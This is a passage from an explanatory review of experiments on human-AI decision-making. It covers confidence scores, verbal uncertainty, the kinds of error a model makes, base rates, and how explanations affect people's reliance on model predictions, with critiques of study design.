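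Participants also had good reason to ignore the scores. For three of the four models, confidence was not significantly correlated with whether the model was right on the forty dates. The models with high scores that were right on only 55 percent of the first dates were badly overconfident, since every score was at least 80 percent. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a newer study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence was again not a strong predictor of switching.

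### Estimating the person's chance of being right

A confidence score of 60 percent is a reason to reject a prediction only if the person's own chance of being right is higher. People often judge that chance badly, so *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) estimated it for them. The study used the income task with five attributes and 289 participants. Each participant first judged 20 profiles alone. Software turned these answers into rules that the participant could correct, such as predicting a high income for married people with many years of education. For each new profile, the software applied the rules to the ten most similar people in the training data and calculated how often the rules were right, giving more weight to the closest matches.

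In a preliminary study, when only the person or only the model was right, comparing this estimate with the model's confidence identified which was right in 76 percent of cases. Trusting the model when its confidence was above 70 percent did so in 67 percent.

In the main experiment, the model was right on 14 of 20 profiles. Its confidence averaged 60 percent on half of them, where it was right on six of ten, and 80 percent on the other half, where it was right on eight. The groups differed in what they saw:

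| Help with the last 20 profiles | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 72.0% |
| Prediction, with the model's and the person's estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Prediction, but the person had to answer first if their own chance was higher | 76.7% |
| Explanation only if the person's chance was higher, otherwise prediction and explanation | 75.4% |

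The model was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, so following it indiscriminately would have lowered their accuracy by up to two points. Showing only the model's confidence scores did not change their accuracy. All three designs that used the person's estimated chance of being right produced complementarity, meaning that people using them were more accurate than both the model and the unaided group.

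The improvement over confidence scores alone was significant only for the group that sometimes had to answer first (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for the other two). That design changed both the procedure and the information. Making people answer first, or hiding the prediction, may reduce their acceptance of wrong advice regardless of which cases the software picks. Showing that the estimates themselves helped would have required a group in which the software picked the same number of cases at random. All participants also judged the same 20 profiles, so the result may depend on which six the model got wrong.

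Another approach is to help people judge how often they themselves are right. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), the model was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who received this help made final decisions that were more accurate than both their own first answers and the model's. Participants without the help did not outperform the model. Overreliance did not change significantly, however, so people still accepted many of the model's mistakes.

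### Overconfident and underconfident models

The confidence scores in the income experiments were calibrated, but those of many deployed systems are not. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept a model's accuracy at 70 percent and varied its average confidence. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65 percent of the time. The researchers ran two experiments with 126 participants each. In the second, they told participants whether the model was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

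| Average confidence of a 70% accurate model | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Overconfidence made people accept wrong advice more often, 41 percent of the time compared with 28 percent for the model whose average confidence was 70 percent. Only about a quarter of participants noticed that an overconfident or underconfident model was miscalibrated. Telling participants about the miscalibration raised that share to about three quarters but did not significantly improve their decisions. Once told, those with the overconfident model accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. They had lost trust in the model's predictions as well as its confidence scores, although its accuracy had not changed.

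Li and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its average confidence equals its accuracy. This is weaker than calibration within bins, since a model could meet it even if its confidence was highest on the cases it got wrong. The experiment therefore shows the harm from moving average confidence up or down, but not how much people gained from differences in confidence between cases.

People can learn to correct for miscalibration if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and after each of the 50 trials participants learned whether it had been right.

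| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44 percent of participants failed to learn that high confidence meant a probable mistake. The task made learning easy, though, because the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped (an ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly) and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. In the photograph experiment, participants got only ten practice cases with feedback, and the scores were much less informative.

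Confidence scores can also change how people express their own certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with a model that was 94 percent accurate, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 percent, another saw more cautious, badly calibrated ones, and a third saw only yes or no. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group.

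The best description of a model may therefore not be the best teaching material. If people report their own confidence after seeing a model's scores, their answers will probably partly reflect those scores.

### Confidence in words

Language models often use phrases to express confidence, and people react strongly to them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". All the rates the paper lists are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. Even so, a slight change of wording could affect reliance more than a large difference in stated accuracy did in the speed-dating experiments.

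People react this way even when the confidence labels carry no information. Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, tested people's memory of household scenes and showed them answers supposedly given by an AI or human partner. Each answer was labelled "very likely", "likely" or "as likely as not". In one experiment, half the answers with each label were wrong, yet people followed answers with the two more confident labels more often than the rest. They received no feedback that would have shown them the labels were uninformative.

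Wording that matches the model's internal confidence can help people judge its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers worded each explanation according to the model's confidence. People's confidence in the answers then came closer to the models' accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The exact wording matters too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. In their own experiment, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. One group saw the model's uncertainty for the whole answer, another for each step of the reasoning and a third for each word, while a fourth saw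 none. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 percent in every group. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent, but there was no significant evidence that the increase was selective. Showing uncertainty for each step made people check less. They clicked links on 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent.

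The sampling trap applies here too. The researchers chose four questions the model had answered correctly and four it had answered wrongly, which set its accuracy at 50 percent. Following such a model more often, without being more selective about when to follow it, can't change participants' accuracy. If the model had been right on 80 percent of the questions, the same rise in agreement would have added between three and four percentage points to their accuracy, and word highlighting might have appeared to help.

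### Choosing what to show

An experiment to find how accurate a model must be to help people should vary overall accuracy and leave out confidence scores. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a model that is 90 percent accurate shows higher scores on average than one that is 60 percent accurate. If people see those scores, the researcher can't tell whether the accuracy or the scores changed their behaviour. Showing scores can also change the ratio of s_w to s_c, so a break-even accuracy measured with them applies only to models with similarly informative scores.

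To test whether people can recognize a model's mistakes, the experimenter should keep overall accuracy fixed and show each participant confidence scores that vary from case to case, except for a control group that sees the same predictions without scores. Before the main study, the experimenter should check that the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones and that people outperform the model at some confidence level. If people don't outperform it at any level, showing the scores can at best lead them to follow the model more.

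Showing participants both the model's stated accuracy and its confidence scores makes sense when the question is which kind of information people use, or when the experiment imitates a real system that displays both. The experiment then needs four groups, which see only the accuracy figure, only the confidence scores, both or neither. Every participant in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment saw both, so the results show how people responded to different values of each, but not whether adding confidence scores to an accuracy figure has any effect.

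## Choosing which errors the model makes

Two equally accurate models can make very different mistakes, so an experimenter who lowers a model's accuracy has to choose which kind of errors to add. That choice can affect how much people like the model, how often they follow it and which mistakes they make themselves.

### Two ways to make 15 mistakes in 100 cases

Suppose that 20 of 100 emails are fraudulent and that two filters each classify 85 of the 100 correctly:

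| | Alarm-prone filter | Miss-prone filter |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Misses | 2 | 13 |
| False alarms | 13 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 18 / 31 = 58% | 7 / 9 = 78% |
| Recall | 18 / 20 = 90% | 7 / 20 = 35% |

Someone using the alarm-prone filter gets 31 warnings, 13 of them false, but she can mostly ignore the other 69 emails because only two are fraudulent. The miss-prone filter gives nine warnings, seven of them correct, but 13 of the other 91 emails are fraudulent, so she still has to read all 91 carefully.

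The filters also push people's own decisions in different directions. Suppose that a person working alone catches 18 of the 20 frauds and correctly passes 64 of the 80 genuine emails, for an accuracy of 82 percent. She switches on half of her disagreements with the filter when it is right and a quarter when it is wrong, and her errors are independent of the filter's among both the frauds and the genuine emails. Applying the break-even formula to each group separately gives these averages:

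| | Alone | With the alarm-prone filter | With the miss-prone filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 20 | 18 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| Genuine emails passed, of 80 | 64 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 86.6% | 86.8% |

Both filters raise her accuracy by nearly five percentage points, but with the miss-prone filter she catches fewer frauds than she would alone. A study that reported only aided accuracy would not show this.

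### A meeting assistant with two kinds of error

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested which errors people would rather put up with. They built a copy of an email inbox with an assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight offered a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. If the assistant missed a request, the participant had to notice it and type in the date and time.

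Participants handled 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant classified half of them correctly, because the researchers wanted the accuracy to fall below the 75 percent that people in a pilot test had expected. One version made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses. The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed the 325 who passed an attention check.

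The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with few false alarms, a common belief among designers, but people preferred the version with more false alarms and fewer misses. On average, people estimated that version's accuracy at about 71 percent and the other's at about 58 percent. Acceptance, which combined five ratings such as whether the assistant was helpful and whether people would use it, averaged 5.65 out of 7 for the version with more false alarms and 5.12 for the other.

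Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the effort needed to correct each type of error explains the result. A reader can ignore a wrongly highlighted sentence after a glance, but recovering from a miss takes careful reading and manual scheduling. The balance can differ in other tasks. They point out that a person who never sees a good film recommendation won't notice the miss, while a bad recommendation is obvious. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, false alarms were more harmful than misses for busy drone pilots, and checking a gauge took the pilots' attention away from flying.

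This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how hard errors were to correct. A direct test would add a version in which the assistant automatically puts meetings in the calendar and users have to delete the wrong ones. If the explanation is right, the preference for false alarms should shrink or reverse.

The experiment also has a flaw that could produce the same result. Each version correctly detected five requests, so the alarm-prone group must have had seven real requests among its 20 emails (five detected and two missed), while the miss-prone group had 13. People in the miss-prone group had almost twice as many meetings to arrange, which may have made them less happy with the assistant regardless of which errors it made.

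The wording of the accuracy question may have contributed too. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meetings", which sounds like a question about recall. The alarm-prone version had a recall of 71 percent, the same as its average rating. But the miss-prone version had a recall of 38 percent, well below its average rating of 58, so recall alone can't explain the ratings.

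### Preparing people for the errors

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried three ways of adjusting people's expectations before they used the assistant: a gauge showing that the assistant was 50 percent accurate, a set of example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, and a slider for choosing between fewer and more detections. In a preliminary study without the email task, each had its intended effect. The gauge lowered expected accuracy from about 79 to 68 percent, still well above the true figure. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

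In the main experiment, these methods raised acceptance only for the miss-prone version. Acceptance averaged 5.23 among people who saw one of the three methods and 4.56 among those who saw none. The methods made no significant difference for the alarm-prone version, perhaps because it had not disappointed people in the first place. When the researchers analyzed each method separately, only the slider had a significant benefit, but the groups had about 20 people each and the three methods did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers also tested combinations of the methods but excluded them from the analysis because those groups had differed in acceptance before using the assistant.

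### Asking people to weigh precision against recall

An earlier method needs no working system. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, described imaginary applications and asked people how acceptable they would find various levels of accuracy. One application tracked the use of household appliances. In a typical scenario, the participant imagined using a clothes dryer ten times. The system detected eight of these uses, and twice reported the dryer when another appliance was running. Each application had 16 such scenarios, combining four levels of precision with four levels of recall, from 50 to 100 percent.

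The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to each measure. Their best-fitting model predicted acceptability from a weighted geometric mean,

precision^α × recall^(1 − α),

where α is between 0 and 1. People with an α of 0 care only about recall, those with an α of 1 care only about precision, and those with an α of 0.5 care about both equally.

| Application | Estimated α |
|---|---|
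| Burglar alarm that sends the owner a text message | 0.36 |
| Rain forecast | 0.46 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| App that locates colleagues at work | 0.49 |
| Burglar alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |

The most informative comparison is between the two burglar alarms, which detect the same thing and differ only in what happens next. People tolerated more false alarms to catch more burglars when the alarm sent a text message, because a needless text is a small nuisance. They gave precision more weight when a false alarm would bring the police. The difference was modest but credible in the statistical analysis, and it fits the idea that people mind an error more when its consequences are worse.

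By this formula, people would prefer the alarm-prone email filter to the miss-prone one for any α below about 0.76, and every application in the table has an α in that range. This is an extrapolation, because the miss-prone filter's recall of 35 percent is outside the range that Kay and colleagues tested.

The ratings are also hypothetical and came from small samples, with 50 people for the first four applications and 22 for the rain forecast. In the forecast study, participants also rated weather services they used, whose accuracy the researchers knew. They were less sensitive to differences in accuracy between these services than between imaginary ones, and more tolerant of errors overall. The survey is an easy way to choose which kinds of error to test, but it can't show how people would react to them in use or what decisions they would make.

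### Shifting the errors and measuring decisions

In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 58 of its players. Each player judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI on another 40, and then judged a final 40 with the AI but without feedback. Half of the vessels were stalled. In all three groups of players, the AI was right on 30 of the 40 videos, and the groups differed only in which ten it got wrong. Because "stalled" counts as a yes, people's specificity (the share of true no cases they get right) is the share of flowing vessels they recognize.

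| AI's errors in 40 videos | Accuracy, alone → with AI | Stalled vessels recognized | Flowing vessels recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 66% → 72% | 57% → 66% | 75% → 79% |
| 1 false alarm, 9 misses | 66% → 72% | 56% → 60% | 75% → 84% |
| 9 false alarms, 1 miss | 68% → 77% | 59% → 72% | 77% → 81% |

Players were better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones, perhaps because the ordinary game shows four times as many flowing vessels. An AI that rarely missed a stall was therefore strong on the type they found harder. Inkpen and colleagues found that players improved significantly on a type of vessel only if the AI was better at it than they were. The AI with many false alarms recognized only 55 percent of flowing vessels, but the players who used it did not get worse at recognizing them.

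The differences in overall accuracy are much less certain. With about 20 players per group, the three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then looked at the 33 players of middling skill. Accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent among the eight who had the alarm-prone AI, and by only about four points with each of the other AIs. The researchers report a significant difference between the three groups of middling players, but they averaged accuracy with and without the AI, so the difference partly reflects how much better those eight were to begin with.

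The break-even formula suggests that the true differences are small. Players with these strengths and weaknesses would gain about 5.6 percentage points from the AI with many false alarms, 5.4 from the balanced one and 5.1 from the one with many misses, if they switched at the pooled rates of Berger and colleagues and errors were independent within each type of vessel. The type of error would affect accuracy more than this only if people found one type easier to reject.

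Inkpen and colleagues believe that people resist an AI's false alarms more easily than its misses, because players accepted about 32 percent of the alarm-prone AI's wrong recommendations and 52 percent of the miss-prone AI's. But players answered only once, after seeing the AI's recommendation, so these figures include mistakes they would have made anyway. Working alone, players in these groups mistook 23 percent of flowing vessels for stalled ones and 44 percent of stalled vessels for flowing ones. If the simulated errors fell on videos of ordinary difficulty, players who ignored the AI would have matched about 25 percent of the alarm-prone AI's errors and 42 percent of the miss-prone AI's. That difference would account for most of the gap, so there is little evidence that false alarms were easier to resist. A two-step version, in which players answer both before and after seeing the recommendation,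 could measure resistance directly.

The study also had no group that continued without the AI. Players received feedback on 40 videos between the two tests, so some of the improvement in every group may have come from practice.

### Two thresholds for the same detector

Simulated errors may not resemble those of a real model. With a real model, researchers can change the balance between false positives and false negatives by moving its decision threshold, the score above which it predicts yes. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues did this in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection* (2026), using a system that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. Six radiologists read images from 375 patients, first alone and then with the system set to one of two thresholds. At least a month later, they repeated both readings, this time with the system set to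 the other threshold.

For nodules and other opacities in the lungs, the system had a recall of 97 percent and a specificity of 39 percent at the low threshold, and 93 and 55 percent at the high threshold. Radiologists using the system had a specificity of 52 percent at the low threshold and 57 percent at the high one. Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the threshold influenced the radiologists' performance.

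This is doubtful because the radiologists' specificity without help already differed by almost as much, at 55 percent in the low-threshold sessions and 59 percent in the high-threshold ones. At both thresholds, the system raised recall by about three percentage points and lowered specificity by about two. Moving the threshold removed a quarter of the system's false alarms but changed its effect on specificity by less than one percentage point.

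The system's accuracy also differed between thresholds. It was right on 61 percent of the images at the low threshold and 69 percent at the high one, but the radiologists' accuracy barely changed with its help at either. At the low threshold, the system was seven points less accurate than the radiologists working alone, yet it lowered their accuracy by less than half a point. With its help, the radiologists found four or five more of the 139 cases with opacities and made about as many extra false alarms.

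### Preferring a model and deciding well with it

Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much people liked each version of the assistant, but didn't report whether people handled their emails better with one than with the other. Their test of methods for adjusting expectations shows that acceptance can change without any sign of better decisions. In the miss-prone group, people who had seen one of these methods showed higher acceptance than people who had not, but across the two versions, task accuracy did not differ significantly between those who had seen a method and those who had not.

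Decisions can also change without affecting how people rate the model. In the stalled-vessel experiment, players rated the three AIs almost identically, at 3.35, 3.31 and 3.29 out of 5, although the AIs had changed different parts of the players' performance. Most players thought the AI made equal numbers of errors on both types of vessel, whichever version they had. Players whose accuracy improved rated the AI as more helpful than those whose accuracy fell, but the two groups may also differ in skill and in how they used the advice.

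None of these experiments shows people preferring a model that leads them to worse decisions, but it could easily happen. Suppose each false alarm a person accepts leads to an investigation that costs twice as much as a miss. Following the alarm-prone filter on all 100 emails then costs 13 × 2 + 2 = 28, compared with 2 × 2 + 13 = 17 for the miss-prone filter. If another department pays, the person may still prefer the filter that finds more frauds. An experiment therefore needs to measure preferences and decisions separately.

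### An AI that predicts one disease too often

In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues on colds, influenza and dengue, the balanced and unbalanced AIs were both right on 30 of the 60 cases that participants saw. The unbalanced AI was trained on nearly nine times as many dengue cases as cold and influenza cases combined, so it predicted dengue too often. Participants switched to its correct advice 12 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the balanced AI. They gave up correct answers for its wrong advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the balanced AI.

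Both switch rates were lower for the unbalanced AI, but the rate for right advice fell much further, so the ratio s_w / s_c rose from 0.76 to about 2.1. By the break-even formula, the balanced AI could help people even if it was somewhat less accurate than they were, while the unbalanced one would have to be considerably more accurate. The pattern of errors can therefore change the break-even accuracy as well as the kind of mistakes people make.

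The researchers suggest that people noticed the bias and stopped trusting the AI even when it was right. Another possible explanation is that the researchers told participants in the instructions that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but generated equal numbers of cases of each disease. A participant who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but lost marks for doing so whenever the patient had dengue.

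The experiment also looked for base rate neglect. Before seeing advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, although the instructions said colds were more common. Advice from the unbalanced AI doubled the odds of a dengue answer compared with advice from the balanced one. As the trials went on, participants using the unbalanced AI also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice. The researchers added this analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so the result needs replication. If it holds, the first answers in a two-step study can gradually take on the model's bias and no longer measure how people would do without the model.

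### When half the patients have cancer

Experimenters often raise the share of yes cases so that participants see enough of them, which can change the errors people make even without a model. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists read the mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with an AI whose threshold suited ordinary screening. The radiologists did not know how many of the women had cancer.

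| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 80% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realized that cancer was common in the set and became more likely to suspect it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the original readers were different people and could see each woman's biopsy history and symptoms.

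With the AI's help, the radiologists' errors became more like the AI's. Their accuracy rose by six percentage points, but they found 23 fewer cancers. If only one woman in 200 had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, the AI would appear to raise accuracy by 19 points, because nearly all the cases would be healthy women. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians working alone, with an AI, and with an AI that withholds some predictions. Similarly, withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased the number of misses.

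### Setting the base rate and both error rates

Every group in an experiment should have the same base rate, and researchers should report it along with the model's false alarm rate and miss rate in each group. These three figures determine accuracy:

accuracy = base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

The error rates also determine precision, which depends heavily on the base rate. The alarm-prone email filter has a precision of 58 percent when a fifth of emails are fraudulent. With the same error rates, its precision would be 85 percent if half were fraudulent and only 10 percent if one in 50 were. The proportion of warnings that participants see are false would therefore vary widely, even with the same filter.

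If an experiment is meant to vary accuracy, the ratio of false alarms to misses should stay the same. With 50 yes cases and 50 no cases, a model that is 80 percent accurate might make 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and one that is 60 percent accurate might make 20 of each. If the less accurate model made 30 false alarms and 10 misses, people might follow it less because of the additional false alarms, and the researcher could not separate that effect from the effect of accuracy.

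An experiment that varies the type of error should keep accuracy the same. Moving a real model's threshold usually changes its accuracy, but the model is often equally accurate at two thresholds, one on each side of the most accurate one. Simulated predictions give exact control, but some of the errors may fall on cases that no real model would get wrong, where people can easily spot them.

Researchers should also report people's false alarms and misses separately, with and without the model. This takes more data than measuring accuracy alone. To estimate, within five percentage points, the share of yes cases that people catch, a study needs up to about 385 decisions on yes cases, even if the decisions are independent. If 20 percent of cases are yes cases, that means more than 1,900 decisions in each group.

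## Adding explanations to more and less accurate models

Developers add explanations to predictions so that people can check the model's reasoning. If this works, people who see explanations should accept more of the model's right predictions and fewer of its wrong ones. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the explanation depends on whether the prediction is right. But an explanation may only make the model more convincing, and then people will accept more of its predictions, both right and wrong.

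### Persuasive and diagnostic explanations

Take the earlier example of people who are right 65 percent of the time alone, make errors independently of the model, and switch on half of their disagreements when the model is right and a quarter when it is wrong. Suppose that a persuasive explanation raises both switch rates by ten percentage points. A diagnostic explanation raises the rate for right predictions by ten points and lowers the rate for wrong ones by ten. The break-even formula gives these aided accuracies:

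| Model accuracy | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Diagnostic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 77.4% | 79.4% | 81.4% |
| 65% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 75.2% |
| 45% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 69.1% |

The persuasive explanation helps with the strong model, does nothing when the model is as accurate as the person, and does harm with the weak one. In general, an explanation that raises s_c and s_w by the same amount Δ changes aided accuracy by

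Δ(a − b) − Δ(h − b) = Δ(a − h).

The effect of an explanation on decision accuracy can therefore depend on how accurate the model is, even if people respond to the explanation the same way regardless. The persuasive explanation also raises the break-even accuracy from 48 to 52 percent, because it brings the ratio of the two switch rates closer to one.

An experiment with a very accurate model distinguishes the two kinds of explanation poorly. With the 85 percent model, both improve decisions, and their effects differ by only 2 points. The difference is 4.5 points when the person and the model are equally accurate and about 7 points with the 45 percent model. Reporting s_c and s_w separately distinguishes the two kinds directly, whatever the model's accuracy.

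### Highlighted words at three levels of accuracy

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied accuracy and explanations in the same experiment. Participants first judged alone whether each of 15 tweets was offensive. They then judged the same tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's predictions beside them. The classifier was right on 97, 76 or 3 percent of test tweets, depending on the group. The researchers produced the worst classifier by training the best one's network on reversed labels.

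One third of the groups saw no explanation. The others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words drawn at random. To check the highlights, the researchers gave each classifier only the four words. It made the same prediction as for the whole tweet at least 97 percent of the time with the most important words and 72 to 77 percent of the time with random words, so even the random highlights carried some information about the prediction.

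The switch rates below are shares of the opportunities each person had to switch in that direction:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust (1 to 5) | Switched to right predictions | Switched to wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | Real | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | Real | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
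| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | Real | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust at any level of accuracy. With the most accurate classifier, the real highlights made people much more likely to change a right answer to match a wrong prediction, even though these people reported less trust than those who saw no highlights. The other two classifiers showed no such effect. Explanations and accuracy therefore interacted, but not in the way hoped, because faithful explanations did not reduce the acceptance of wrong predictions by any useful amount at any level of accuracy.

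The largest effect in the table rests on very few decisions. The 286 valid participants were split into groups of about 32, and those using the best classifier each saw only about one wrong prediction. The rise from 6 to 36 percent therefore comes from roughly ten people. It would also matter little in practice, because if a classifier errs on 3 percent of cases, this rise can't lower people's accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

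Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier, but their bad classifier was unusually easy to recognize. The experiment used only tweets on which all the annotators had agreed, and the classifier got nearly all of them wrong. A model that is right 55 or 60 percent of the time is a more realistic danger, but the experiment tested no classifier with an accuracy between 3 and 76 percent.

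### Explanations that make a model look worse

An explanation can also lower people's opinion of a model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, labeled by a simulated classifier that was either 95 or 70 percent accurate. Some students saw boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, others saw boxes around background or nondescript fur, and a third group saw no boxes. The students could tell cats from dogs themselves, so they could see how often the classifier was right.

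Afterwards the students predicted whether the classifier would correctly label each of 50 new photographs. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen meaningful boxes or none. Meaningful boxes did not make the classifier seem more accurate than no boxes did. When asked to estimate accuracy as a percentage, students who had seen meaningful boxes or none tended to guess too high for the 70 percent classifier and about right or slightly too low for the 95 percent one.

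Nourani and colleagues found no interaction between explanation and accuracy. But each of the six groups had only ten students, so the study could reliably detect an interaction only if the harm from meaningless explanations differed between the two classifiers by almost two standard deviations. The study supports the claim that meaningless explanations hurt a model's reputation at both accuracy levels, but not that they hurt it equally.

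A meaningless explanation can still be true. A classifier may have learned to recognize dogs by the grass behind them, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the grass. People who think less of such a classifier may judge well how it will do on indoor photographs, even if they underestimate its accuracy on photographs like those they have seen.

### Explanations for numerical advice

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, had participants estimate jail times in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was high or low, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. Higher accuracy increased both trust and reliance. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when accuracy was high, and a replication gave comparable results. *It seems smart but it acts stupid*,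 an earlier conference paper with the same design, found no general benefit from human-like explanations.

This interaction is desirable if people should rely more on good models, but it doesn't show that explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Explanations that simply persuade people could produce the same pattern. If a human-like explanation raised reliance by a fifth whatever the model's accuracy, reliance might rise from 50 to 60 percent with a good model but only from 20 to 24 percent with a poor one, and an experiment might miss the smaller rise. Everyone in the study by Kahr and colleagues saw an explanation, so the results show the effect of an explanation's style, not of having one at all.

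*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) did include a group without explanations. Its 218 participants read six CVs and rated how well each applicant suited a job, with a system's rating on the same page. Three of the system's ratings were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the rating.

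The researchers designed the charts for the wrong ratings to expose the mistake. One chart showed fluent English counting against an applicant. Yet participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who did not. When the rating was accurate, the charts made little difference. People who saw charts also felt they understood the system better.

Hunsicker and colleagues had not planned this comparison in detail, and they report a p-value below 0.001 for the interaction, while the test statistic beside it implies about 0.007. That is still fairly strong evidence, but it covers only one type of error, since every wrong rating was too low by the same proportion. They based their charts on ones by Wang and Yin, whose work they list among the studies in which explanations did help people notice inaccurate outputs. Apparently, the same format can help people in one task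 and mislead them in another.

### When the person and the model are equally accurate

Lai and Tan's heatmaps for hotel reviews could raise people's accuracy just by getting them to follow a model much more accurate than they were. To avoid this problem, researchers turned to tasks on which people and models are about equally accurate.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this work, in particular a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues. The 2021 paper's tasks included judging whether a text was positive or negative and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations, including some written by people, led participants to accept more right predictions and more wrong ones. Participants' decisions were no more accurate with explanations than with the predictions alone.

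The formula predicts this for a persuasive explanation. When a equals h, Δ(a − h) is zero however large Δ is, so explanations can change behaviour a great deal without changing accuracy. If the sample is big enough, a null result for accuracy in a matched experiment is good evidence against a large diagnostic effect. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of explanations with confidence scores had nine people per group, which is too few to provide that evidence.

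The matched design, in which the model is about as accurate as its users, can show that an explanation fails to help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the explanation's persuasive effect harms decisions only when the model is less accurate than its users, and improves them only when the model is more accurate, so the matched design can't show either result.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

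Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that people choose how much effort to spend. If reading an explanation closely takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it, and many will accept the prediction. They therefore expect explanations to reduce overreliance when they make a prediction much easier to check.

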